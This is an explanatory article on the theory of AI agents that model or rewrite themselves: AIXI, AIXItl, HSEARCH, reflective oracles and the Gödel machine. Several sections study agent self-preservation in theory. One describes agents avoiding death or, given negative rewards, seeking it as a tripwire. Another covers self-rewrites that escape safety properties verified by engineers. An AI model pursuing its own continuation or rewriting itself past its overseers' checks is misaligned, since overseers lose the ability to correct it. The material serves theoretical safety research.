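# AI designs that model and rewrite themselves: universal agents, the Gödel machine and their safety

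## What does it mean for an AI system to have a model of itself?

A self-model is the part of an AI system that represents the system itself. Most programs have none. A chess program, for example, represents the board and the rules but not itself. Some proposed designs for general AI have a self-model and use it to choose actions or rewrite their own code. Two of these designs have a detailed mathematical theory. AIXI, defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is an idealised agent that plans by weighing every computable environment it might be in. Later variants of AIXI also predict their own behaviour. The Gödel machine, described in Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), is a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making.

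The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that nobody would need to invent anything after the first such machine. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes the passage.

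### Agents, environments and goals

An agent is a system that receives inputs and produces outputs. Its environment is whatever the outputs act on and the inputs come from. For example, a program that runs a greenhouse reads the thermometers every minute and then sets the heater and the vents. Its environment is the greenhouse, the weather and the grower. The history is the record of every reading and command so far, and the policy is the rule that takes a history and gives the next command. "Heat whenever the last reading is below 18 degrees" is a crude policy that ignores nearly all of the history.

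A utility function assigns a number to each possible course of events, and the agent tries to make that number large. For the greenhouse, the number might be the weight of ripe tomatoes over the season, minus some charge for fuel. A reward is a number that the agent receives as part of its input and tries to accumulate. For example, the grower might weigh each day's harvest and type in the figure. An inflated figure would increase the reward without increasing the harvest, so these two ways of giving an agent a goal are not equivalent.

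They can also coincide, because a designer may define utility as expected total reward. Schmidhuber's standard example does this:

$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the complete internal state of the machine, $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, $t$ is the present and $T$ is the end of the machine's life. $E_\mu$ is the average over possible futures, weighted by a probability distribution $\mu$ that the designers may only partly know. Other formulas would also work, and Schmidhuber mentions ones based on worst-case performance and reward per unit of time.

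The state $s$ includes the machine's program, policy and all, in the same memory as its data. An operation that writes to that memory can therefore change the program. Self-modification is an action by which an agent changes its own program, policy or goal, and the program that runs afterwards is its successor. (The word also covers a separate new agent that the old one builds.)

### Three things that go by the name

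The most literal self-model is the agent's own source code, stored as data. The greenhouse program might store the full text of its instructions as a string that it can read, edit, prove theorems about or run in simulation. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes a program of this sort that simulates its own code for at most $T$ steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version. Without the cap on steps, the simulation might never finish, and the theorem behind the construction would no longer apply.

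A program that has its own code may still be unable to work out quickly what that code will do. If the greenhouse program tried to choose its next command by first simulating itself choosing that command, the simulated copy would have to start its own simulation, and so on, so the program would never issue a command.

A self-model can also be a probability distribution over the agent's own future actions. The greenhouse program might estimate from its records that it opens the vents by seven o'clock on nine out of ten cold mornings. It doesn't need access to its code to do this, because it can predict its own behaviour from past patterns, as it would anything else in the world. The forecast is useful in planning because whether the program should heat now depends on what it will do in the next hour. If it assumes that it will act ideally later and then doesn't, it will plan badly. The forecast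 can also be wrong, sometimes because the agent acted on it.

A self-model can also be a summary of the system's abilities and goals. For the greenhouse program, the summary might record that the program's temperature forecasts are good for six hours and poor after that, that the program cannot tell a stuck vent from a draught, and that its goal is a large harvest. An agent can use such a summary to decide which tasks to attempt and when to call the grower, but the summary is far too coarse to support a rewrite of the code. It may also be inaccurate. For example, the goal it lists may differ from the one the policy actually pursues.

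A system may have one of these without the others. Present-day large language models are a mixed case. Zhang and colleagues reviewed experiments on them and concluded that the models show only "quasi-introspection", meaning that they monitor their own performance to some extent but lack complete access to a description of their own parameters and the mechanisms that run them. This conclusion, which appears in a preprint, is a judgement about architecture, and the researchers caution that it does not follow from computability theory alone.

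### How a program can contain its own full description

Seemingly, no program could hold a complete description of itself, because the description would be part of the program and would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* puts the problem slightly differently: one would apparently need to know the finished machine in advance to build a machine that outputs its own description.

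The way out is to store part of the text and compute the rest. Here is an instruction in English that does it:

> Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who carries this out writes down the instruction itself, complete with its quoted part. The quotation does not contain a further quotation. It contains only the first half of the instruction, and following the instruction supplies the second half. The same trick works in the programming language Python:

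```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The string `c` is a template with a gap in it, and the last command fills the gap with the template itself.

John von Neumann had found the same arrangement in the late 1940s, when he asked how a machine could build a copy of itself. In his design, as Zhang and colleagues recount it, one component builds whatever a blueprint describes, another copies blueprints without interpreting them, and a controller runs the two in turn. The blueprint describes these three components but not itself. The controller directs the copying of the blueprint and the building of a new machine from one copy, then attaches the other copy to the new machine. This avoids the regress because the machine follows the blueprint once as instructions and copies it once without interpreting it.

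The logician Stephen Kleene had already proved the general result in 1938. It is known as his second recursion theorem, and Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, states it in a form close to programming. Write $[\![p]\!](q, d)$ for the output of program $p$ on the inputs $q$ and $d$. Then for every such $p$ there is a program $p^*$ with

$$[\![p^*]\!](d) = [\![p]\!](p^*, d) \quad \text{for every input } d.$$

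For any program $p$ that takes a program text and some data as its two inputs, there is a program $p^*$ that takes only the data and does what $p$ would do if given the text of $p^*$ and the same data. If $p$ prints its first input, $p^*$ prints its own text. If $p$ checks whether its two inputs are equal, $p^*$ outputs 1 when its input is its own text and 0 otherwise.

The proof builds $p^*$ explicitly using a specialiser, a routine that takes a two-input program and a value and returns a one-input program with that value already written in as the first input. A helper program $h$ receives $q$ and $d$, specialises $q$ to $q$ itself, and passes the result to $p$ together with $d$. The program $p^*$ is $h$ specialised to $h$. When $p^*$ starts, it holds a quoted copy of $h$, which it first specialises to $h$. Since $p^*$ was built the same way, the result is the text of $p^*$, which it passes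 to $p$. By Jones's account, $p^*$ contains exactly two copies of the instructions of $p$ and of the specialiser, the second of which is inside the quoted $h$.

In practice, there are easier ways to give a program access to its own text than Kleene's method. Jones describes an experiment in which a factorial program built by that method took exponential time, because an interpreter ended up interpreting itself at many nested levels. The experimenters avoided this by adding to their language a constant whose value is the text of the running program. The Gödel machine similarly lets its internal routines read any part of the machine's memory, including the code. Kleene's theorem shows that self-description involves no contradiction, even in a language with no built-in way for a program to read its own code.

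The theorem does not guarantee self-understanding. A closely related version states that for every computable way of transforming programs, some program behaves exactly as its transformed version does. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) cautions that the two match in behaviour, not in text. For example, if all programs are numbered and the transformation replaces program $n$ with program $n+1$, then for some $e$ the programs $e$ and $e+1$ compute the same function, even though their numbers differ. The theorem gives no procedure for deciding whether two arbitrary programs behave alike. An agent may therefore have the complete text of both itself and a proposed replacement, and still be unable to tell whether the replacement would act as it does.

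### Why self-modification is a safety matter

Suppose engineers establish that the greenhouse program never heats above 40 degrees, and the program then writes a version 2 that should produce a larger harvest. The engineers' finding applies to version 1 and does not automatically hold for version 2. Ordinary machine learning raises a milder form of this problem, since learning also changes a program's behaviour. There, engineers can put the temperature limit in code that learning does not change, but they cannot do this if the program can rewrite all of its code.

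Yampolskiy expects that repeated self-improvement may change most of a system's source code from one generation to the next, so much that it is unclear what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. He suggests thinking of such a system as one that tries to create a different system that is better at the same goals. He also points out that "better" is hard to define for general-purpose software, because a gain in one area may come with a loss in another.

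A safety property survives any number of rewrites, by induction, if the first program has it and every program that has it switches only to successors that also have it. The second condition is much harder to establish. It requires a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed rewrite, and this procedure must evaluate programs that have not yet run and may be more capable than the program evaluating them. The procedure can use tests, which cover the cases that someone tried, or require a proof, which covers every case that its axioms describe, provided the axioms are true.

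### Proof and its limits

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, both specified exactly enough that a machine can check whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. A proof is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. Peano arithmetic is a standard example of a formal system, with axioms that describe addition, multiplication and induction on the natural numbers.

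A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if it always proves one or the other. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can still prove false statements. An agent that reasons in such a system can make no errors in its proof and still accept a harmful rewrite.

Kurt Gödel published two theorems about such systems in 1931. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the first roughly as follows: any consistent formal system $F$ that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete, so it can neither prove nor disprove some statement in its own language. Gödel's method is a relative of the self-printing program. He constructed an arithmetical statement $G$ that amounts to "$F$ does not prove $G$". If $F$ did prove $G$, a machine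 could verify the proof, and $F$ is strong enough to reproduce that verification, so $F$ would also prove that it proves $G$. That contradicts $G$, and $F$ would be inconsistent. (Showing that $F$ cannot *disprove* $G$ takes a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser found a way to do without it in 1936.)

According to the second theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The argument above shows that if $F$ is consistent, then $F$ does not prove $G$, which is what $G$ means. This argument can be formalized within $F$, so if $F$ could prove its own consistency, it could also prove $G$, which a consistent $F$ cannot do. The theorem also gives an example of a consistent system that is not sound. If $F$ is consistent, adding the false axiom "$F$ is inconsistent" produces a system that is still consistent, because a contradiction would mean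 that $F$ could prove its own consistency.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that provability is always relative to a particular system, and that a statement one system $F$ cannot prove is trivially provable in another that has it as an axiom. Gödel therefore did not show, as people often think, that some truths are beyond all proof. A stronger system may prove that $F$ is consistent, but it cannot prove its own consistency. Some weak systems escape both of Gödel's theorems, such as the arithmetic of addition without multiplication, but they are too weak to describe how programs in general run, which an agent reasoning about its own code needs to do. Such an agent therefore cannot prove, in the system it uses, that the system is consistent. This matters most when the agent has to judge a successor that relies on the same system. Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's second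 theorem, makes this difficulty precise.

### Computable and limit-computable

Programs are also limited in what they can calculate, regardless of what they can prove. A function is computable if some program, given any input, eventually stops with the right answer. Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed an exact definition in the 1930s, and the definitions turned out to be equivalent. The best-known problem that is not computable is determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. There is a definite answer for each program, but no single program can give the right answer in every case.

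A function is limit-computable if some program produces a sequence of guesses that changes only finitely often and settles on the right answer. The stopping question passes this weaker test. A program can start with the guess "it never stops", run the program in question, and change the guess if that program stops. The guess changes at most once and is correct from some point on. But there is no general way to tell that this point has come, since a program that has run for a year may stop tomorrow. The distinction is useful for idealised agents such as AIXI, which no program can carry out exactly. If an agent's policy is limit-computable, some program's guesses at the next action will eventually settle on the right one, but a real agent would have to act without knowing whether they had settled.

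## How does AIXI choose its actions, and what does it know about itself?

AIXI is a formula for the best next action. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, explains that this action is limit-computable, meaning that a program's guesses would eventually settle on it, though extremely slowly. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, compare AIXI to an idealised chess computer that plays perfectly by checking every combination of moves. AIXI does the same with actions of any kind, for every computable way the world might be.

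### Weighting the possible environments

The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent outputs an action $y_k$, and the environment returns an input $x_k$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_k$. AIXI treats the environment as an unknown program $q$ that reads the actions and writes the inputs. Before any evidence comes in, each such program gets the weight

$$2^{-\ell(q)}$$

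where $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments start out more probable than complicated ones. The weight is also the chance that someone who tossed a coin $\ell(q)$ times, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails, would write out $q$. It depends slightly on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be longer in another.

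Updating on the history is then simple. Given the same actions, a program always writes the same inputs. If those inputs differ from the ones the agent actually received, the program drops out. The others keep their weights, and dividing each weight by the total gives its probability. (A random environment corresponds to a large collection of deterministic programs, which differ in how the chance events turn out.)

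Suppose that the greenhouse program from the previous section worked this way, and that only two programs fit its history, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Real ones would be far longer. The weights are $1/8$ and $1/32$, which add up to $5/32$, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. In the 3-bit program the weather stays cool. The 5-bit program adds a heat wave. The reward for the next cycle depends on the action:

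| Action | Cool weather (0.8) | Heat wave (0.2) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 5 | 0 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.0 |
| Open the vents | 3 | 10 | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4 |

With one cycle left, AIXI opens the vents, even though heating is better in the more probable environment.

### Planning by turns

With two cycles left and the same rewards in each, AIXI also takes into account what it will have learned by the second cycle. Whichever action it takes first, the reward reveals which program is true, so AIXI can then choose the best action for the actual weather. Opening the vents first gives an expected total reward of 0.8 × (3 + 5) + 0.2 × (10 + 10) = 10.4, and heating first gives 10. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance could expect at most 8.8.

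To capture this, the formula alternates between choosing the best action and averaging over the inputs that might follow:

$$y_k = \arg\max_{y_k}\sum_{x_k}\max_{y_{k+1}}\sum_{x_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{y_m}\sum_{x_m}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(y_{1:m})=x_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $k$ is the current cycle and $m$ is the last cycle the agent plans for. The strings $y_{1:m}$ and $x_{1:m}$ contain all the actions and inputs from cycle 1 to cycle $m$, with the real history filling the places before $k$. The innermost sum adds up the weights of every program $q$ that would produce exactly those inputs in response to those actions. This total multiplies the reward $r_k+\dots+r_m$ the agent would collect in that future. Each $\sum$ over an input adds up the results for all possible inputs, each $\max$ over a later action takes the best choice given everything before it, and $\arg\max$ returns the current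 action with the highest result. The weights need no normalising, because dividing every option's result by the same number does not change which is largest.

If the true environment follows some computable probability distribution, AIXI's predictions converge on the true probabilities for the actions it takes. Its actions may still not be optimal, because an early mistake may be irreversible and an action it never tries may be better than any it does try. Hutter states AIXI's universal optimality as a claim he expects to hold, and he acknowledges that no universal agent can come close to the best possible average reward in every environment. He does show that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all environments and better in at least one.

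### An agent outside its world

Hutter models the agent and the environment as two machines joined by two tapes. One tape carries actions to the environment and the other carries inputs back. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access. AIXI is therefore a dualistic agent, meaning that it is outside its environment and interacts with it only through inputs and outputs.

The formula has the same division. The programs $q$ determine which inputs follow from the actions, while the $\max$ signs determine the actions. A program $q$ can describe a storm that cuts the cable to the heater, after which commands to heat have no effect, or a computer in the greenhouse catching fire. But it cannot describe a storm that changes how the agent picks its commands, because $q$ receives the commands and does not choose them.

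AIXI has no self-model in any of the senses described earlier. No hypothesis contains an exact copy of AIXI, because every $q$ is computable and AIXI is not. Its plan includes its own future actions, but only on the assumption that it will keep choosing them by the same rule, with unlimited computing power and an intact memory. Later variants replace this assumption with a learned forecast of the agent's own actions.

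AIXI's formula assumes that its calculation is carried out correctly. This assumption would be false for a real machine that approximated AIXI, because the machine would be part of the world it acted on. Suppose that heat is corrupting the machine's memory. Its plan would give value to a fan only if cooling changed the inputs that the machine expects to receive. Because of this assumption, the plan would give no value to keeping the calculation correct, or to a faster processor as a way of making better decisions.

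### The anvil problem

In the anvil problem, the best-known illustration of this, a physical AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what would happen. None of its hypotheses implies that the anvil would stop it from choosing actions by the usual rule, so it might treat the experiment like any other.

One reply is that AIXI could learn to avoid damage without representing itself. Its designers could add sensors that lower the reward whenever something strikes or overheats the machine it runs on. After a few light knocks, the programs that still fit the history would mostly be ones in which blows to that machine bring low reward, and many of these would predict a very low reward for a heavy blow. The agent would then keep anvils away from the machine without knowing that the machine was itself. Humans offer some support for this reply, since many people have believed in an immaterial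 soul and still looked after their bodies, and people who cannot feel pain often injure themselves badly.

I think the reply works for harms that the designers foresaw and that come with warnings, but is much weaker for harms that come without warning. Hutter describes a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stops for good, which leaves it too little time to learn to recharge. He concludes that such a robot cannot start from scratch and needs some built-in ability to survive, as animals have reflexes, innate behaviour and a protected childhood. That is a sensible engineering answer, but it means that AIXI's early safety would come from its designers rather than from the formula.

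Damage can also alter the agent's choices without destroying it. If engineers interfere with the machine so that it issues a command the formula would not have picked, AIXI continues from the altered record as if it had chosen that command itself. A modified version of AIXI could recompute what it would have commanded and compare this with what its body did. It could then learn that certain physical events corrupt its commands, and avoid those events.

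### Missing probability as death

AIXI has one indirect way to represent its own end. Some programs fit the history so far but then compute forever without producing another input. No general procedure can find and remove them all, since that would require solving the halting problem. The probabilities of all possible next inputs may therefore add up to less than 1.

To see the size of the gap in the greenhouse example, add a third program of 5 bits that fits the history and then falls silent. The weights are now $4/32$, $1/32$ and $1/32$, and the two programs that produce a next input have a combined probability of $5/6$. The missing $1/6$ belongs to the silent program. In general, the missing probability after history $h$ and action $y$ is

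$$L(h, y) = 1 - \sum_{x} \xi(x \mid h, y)$$

where $\xi(x \mid h, y)$ is the probability that AIXI gives to the next input $x$.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret $L$ as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die in this cycle, meaning that it will receive no more inputs and take no more actions. A policy chooses each action from a history that ends in an input, so the agent can't act if no input arrives. They prove that a reward-maximising agent behaves exactly as if, with probability $L$, it entered a permanent state with zero reward. The designer doesn't have to specify this zero, because futures without inputs add nothing to the sum of expected rewards.

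This means that subtracting the same amount from every reward can change an agent's preferences, which it normally would not. Suppose an agent can either die now or collect a reward of 0.6 in each of ten more cycles. Living is worth 6 and death is worth 0. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −4 and death is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to die.

Martin and colleagues prove the corresponding theorems for an agent that already knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative, this agent avoids any action that brings certain and immediate death, provided that some other action has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. They tentatively suggest using this as a tripwire, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself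 further. They also concede that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to end itself is a hard design problem. The theorem doesn't cover what the agent might do to people or things while it looks for a way to die.

AIXI learns a skewed estimate of its risk of death. Suppose it considers two hypotheses equally likely, one in which each cycle carries a 10% risk of death and an otherwise identical one with no risk. Each cycle it survives multiplies the odds in favour of the risky hypothesis by 0.9, so after 20 cycles the probability of that hypothesis has fallen from 50% to about 11%, even if it is true. Only the agent's death could count as evidence for the risky hypothesis, and the agent learns nothing from that. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it actually follows tends to zero, whatever the true risk is.

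Survival makes AIXI overconfident only about dangers it keeps exposing itself to. In their example, one action is always safe and another amounts to jumping off a cliff. An agent that never jumps gathers no evidence about the cliff, so it may keep assigning a high probability to dying if it jumps.

These results describe how AIXI treats the end of its inputs, which is not quite the same as how it would treat the destruction of its computer. Silent programs get their initial weight from their length, and AIXI can never observe its own death. It is unclear whether AIXI would come to connect silence with a falling anvil.

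### AIXItl, a version that a computer could run

Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, is limited to programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. The basic idea is to run every such program and use the best output. It is hard to decide which output is best because the expected reward in AIXI's formula is uncomputable.

Hutter's solution is to have each candidate policy $p$ rate itself. In every cycle it outputs an action together with a number $w_k^p$, its claim about the reward that it can expect from then on. A candidate could win control by exaggerating, so AIXItl admits only those for which there is a proof that they never do. The proof must establish, for every cycle and every possible history, that

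$$w_k^p \le V_k^p$$

where $V_k^p$ is the expected reward of policy $p$ under AIXI's weighting of environments. A candidate may underrate itself. If it cannot justify any positive rating, it can claim zero, which is safe because AIXItl requires rewards that are never negative.

Before its first action, AIXItl writes out every string of length $l_P$, a third limit that the designers choose, and checks whether the string is a proof of this kind. It keeps each program of at most $l$ bits for which it finds a proof. In each cycle it runs all of these programs on the history. A program that takes more than $t$ steps gets a rating of zero for that cycle. The program with the highest rating supplies the action, and a different program may do so in the next cycle.

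The agent checks the proofs once, which takes time of order $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$. Each cycle after that takes time of order $2^l \cdot t$. Even for programs of 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word, the factor $2^l$ is roughly $10^{30}$. The factor $2^{l_P}$ for checking proofs is larger still, since a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

In return, AIXItl's rating is always at least as high as that of any program that fits the limits and has a short enough proof that its ratings are honest. This guarantee covers only justified claims, so it is weaker than a guarantee about results. A program may act very well but have no such proof, or it may need too long to justify a high rating. Another weakness, Hutter points out, is that a program that takes control may have to continue a strategy that a different program began, like a chess player who takes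 over someone else's game halfway through.

### HSEARCH and the fixed searcher

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a related method for problems that have a definite answer, such as multiplying two matrices. Later writers call this algorithm HSEARCH. It starts from a program or formal specification $p^*$ that defines the right answer for each input $x$, and looks for faster programs. Unlike the proofs in AIXItl, each proof it searches for must show that some program $p$ always gives the same answer as $p^*$ and that its running time never exceeds a stated bound $t_p(x)$.

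Three processes share the computer. One uses 10% of the time to go through all possible proofs in order of length. Another uses 10% to calculate the time bounds of the programs found so far for the present input. The third has the remaining 80% and runs whichever program currently has the lowest bound, switching when a better one turns up. The total time is at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

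for every program $p$ that has such a proof. Here $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to calculate the bound, and $c_p$ and $d_p$ are constants that do not depend on $x$. If somebody could in principle prove that a much faster method of multiplying matrices exists, HSEARCH would match it on large enough matrices to within a factor of about 5, without anyone having to discover the method first.

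The constants make this useless in practice. The constant $c_p$ grows as 2 to the power of the proof's length, so finding a proof of 1,000 bits takes more than $10^{300}$ steps. HSEARCH can save its place in the list of proofs so that it only has to search once, but even one search would take far too long.

HSEARCH also cannot prove itself correct in the proof system it searches, which Hutter credits Peter van Emde Boas with noticing. Such a proof would also let the system prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. HSEARCH will therefore never add itself to its list of correct programs, although someone reasoning outside the system can accept that it is correct.

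The searcher is fixed in both designs. AIXItl can hand control to a different program in each cycle, and HSEARCH can switch to a faster method, but neither can change its axioms, the order in which it tries proofs, or the way it divides its time. The factor $2^l$ stays even if there is a short proof that a better search would remove it. Schmidhuber calls such searchers "hardwired", but in his Gödel machine the searcher is part of the code that the machine may rewrite.

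## Can a universal agent predict its own behaviour?

Because AIXI is not computable, none of its hypotheses contains AIXI or any other agent with the same powers. Suppose two neighbouring greenhouses share a boiler and a separate AIXI runs each greenhouse. The heat one receives depends on how much the other demands, so each AIXI's true environment contains the other AIXI, and neither has a hypothesis that fits. *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) objects that real agents, unlike AIXI, are part of their world and cannot be more powerful than it.

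### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

A computer could approximate AIXI's predictions by running all possible programs side by side and keeping a running total of the weights of those that reproduce the history. The total never falls and approaches the right value. A function that some program can approximate from below in this way is called lower semicomputable. This is a stronger property than limit-computability, which allows the approximations to go down as well as up. AIXI's hypotheses cover every lower semicomputable environment, and its weighted mixture of them is itself such an environment.

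AIXI's mixture is lower semicomputable, but its policy is not, because choosing an action requires comparing the values of the options. While a program is still refining its estimates of two values, which estimate is higher can change any number of times. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) reports that with an unlimited planning horizon the policy is not even limit-computable, although an agent that accepts any action within a fixed margin of the best one is limit-computable.

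More powerful hypotheses do not close the gap by themselves. An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can answer. A halting oracle tells whether any given program will stop. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) describes a hierarchy of machines in which each level can use a halting oracle for the level below. Fallenstein and colleagues explain in slides on their paper that a predictor that uses all programs as hypotheses needs a halting oracle, because otherwise it would hang whenever a hypothesis ran forever. But that oracle only handles ordinary programs, and the predictor is now a program with an oracle. If its hypotheses include such programs, it needs a stronger oracle, and the gap reappears one level up.

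The gap removes the usual guarantee for Bayesian learning, which is that predictions converge on the truth if the prior gives the truth some positive probability. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. An agent may still predict well without it.

### Joint AIXI

The most direct repair is to have the agent predict its own actions along with its inputs. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyse such an agent, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Joint AIXI uses a universal mixture $\xi_U$ to predict a single sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$ of actions $a$ and inputs $e$. It then plans with the probabilities this mixture gives to each input after each action.

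The agent's own actions now count as evidence. If hypothesis $\nu_i$ starts with weight $w_i$, then after history $h$ and action $a$ its weight is

$$w_i(ha) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi_U(ha)}$$

where $\nu_i(ha)$ is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the entire sequence, actions included. Suppose that the greenhouse program considers two hypotheses equally likely. In one, a fault makes it order heat on nine mornings out of ten. In the other there is no fault, and it orders heat on one morning out of ten. When AIXI orders heat, the odds of a fault stay even. When joint AIXI orders heat, the probability of a fault rises to 90%.

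That is useful if heat or radiation really can corrupt the agent's commands. But joint AIXI may also avoid ordering heat merely because the order would be bad news about its wiring. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action that would be the best news. In causal decision theory, an agent judges an action only by what it causes.

Joint AIXI still has AIXI's original problem. Its mixture is lower semicomputable but its policy is not, so the mixture contains no rule that the agent's actions follow. Wyeth and Hutter could not find useful guarantees about those actions, so they assumed the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

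Under this assumption, joint AIXI can fail in an environment so simple that a person would see the pattern after a few rounds. In each cycle the agent outputs a bit and the environment returns the same bit as the reward. Ordinary AIXI gives this copying environment some fixed weight from the start, so the probability it assigns to the correct inputs never falls below that weight. For joint AIXI, the corresponding probability shrinks towards zero on some infinite sequence of actions.

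No program can produce that sequence of actions. Joint AIXI is not a program, so this does not rule out joint AIXI choosing the sequence, but nobody has shown that it ever would.

A small change to the mixture removes the failure. Normalisation makes up for the probability lost to silent programs by dividing each remaining probability by the total:

$$\hat{\xi}_U(s \mid h) = \frac{\xi_U(s \mid h)}{\sum_{s'}\xi_U(s' \mid h)}$$

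If the mixture assigns probability 0.6 to a 1 and 0.2 to a 0, the normalised values are 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised probability of the correct input converges to 1 in any deterministic environment that keeps producing inputs, whatever the actions are.

Together the two theorems show that the unnormalised predictor goes wrong by repeatedly giving weight to the possibility that there will be no next bit. If it instead came to expect the wrong bit, normalising would not fix the error. Martin and colleagues interpret this missing probability as death. It is still an open question whether the positive result extends to environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it does.

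### Reflective oracles

A more thorough repair puts the agent and its hypotheses on the same level of computability. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced a device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult it. Given a program $T$ that can toss coins, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$, the question is whether $T$ outputs 1 on $x$ with a probability greater than $p$.

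Write $\lambda(1 \mid x)$ and $\lambda(0 \mid x)$ for the probabilities that $T$ outputs 1 and 0 when it runs with the oracle. In the version that Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, use, an oracle is reflective if it obeys two rules for every query:

$$\lambda(1 \mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the answer is 1}, \qquad \lambda(0 \mid x) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the answer is 0}.$$

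When neither condition holds, the oracle may give either answer, and it may choose at random.

This freedom prevents paradoxes. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite. The program can refer to itself because Kleene's recursion theorem allows it to access its own source code. An oracle that always gave the same answer would always be wrong, because the program outputs 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if it is 0.

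Now suppose the oracle answers 1 with probability $q$, so the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q < 1/2$, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, and the first rule requires the oracle to always answer 1, which contradicts $q < 1/2$. If $q > 1/2$, the second rule requires the oracle to always answer 0, which is also a contradiction. Neither rule applies when $q = 1/2$, so every reflective oracle must answer this query 0 or 1 with equal probability.

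The oracle has more freedom when a program may never produce an output. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for every $p$ below 0.5 and 0 for every $p$ above 0.7. Between those values it may give either answer, which in effect divides the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs. A program can approximate the probability that the oracle assigns by querying it with successive fractions.

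The original proof that reflective oracles exist gives no way to construct one. Leike and colleagues showed that at least one of them is limit-computable, by the following search:

1. List all possible queries in a fixed order.
2. At stage $k$, consider only the first $k$ queries, and only answer probabilities that are multiples of $2^{-k}$. At stage 2, for instance, each of two queries can get 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, which makes 25 candidate tables of answers.
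3. Run each program in those queries for $k$ steps with a candidate table in place of the oracle, and discard the table if it breaks one of the two rules. This takes a finite time.
4. Extend a surviving table to stage $k+1$ by adding a query and refining the earlier answers slightly. If no extension survives, go back and try another table.

Each stage has finitely many tables, so the search can go back to a given stage only finitely often. It never runs out of tables, because rounding off the answers of a reflective oracle always gives a table that survives. The early answers therefore eventually stop changing, and the tables converge on a reflective oracle.

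The first proof covered only programs that output 0 or 1. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to any finite set of symbols, with separate types for actions and inputs.

### An agent inside its own class

Reflective AIXI expands AIXI's hypotheses to the class of all programs that can consult a reflective oracle. A program in this class can compute the mixture over all of them, so the mixture is itself one of the hypotheses, as it is in AIXI. Unlike AIXI's policy, Reflective AIXI's policy is also in the class, because the agent can use the oracle to compare its options.

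Take the earlier example in which heating was worth 4.0 and opening the vents 4.4, and divide by 10 so that the values lie between 0 and 1. The agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V(\text{heat}) - V(\text{vents}) + 1}{2} = \frac{0.40 - 0.44 + 1}{2} = 0.48$$

and asks whether this exceeds one half. It does not, so the answer is 0 and the agent opens the vents. If the two values were equal, the oracle might answer at random, but then either action would be optimal. Plain AIXI gets stuck on exactly this comparison.

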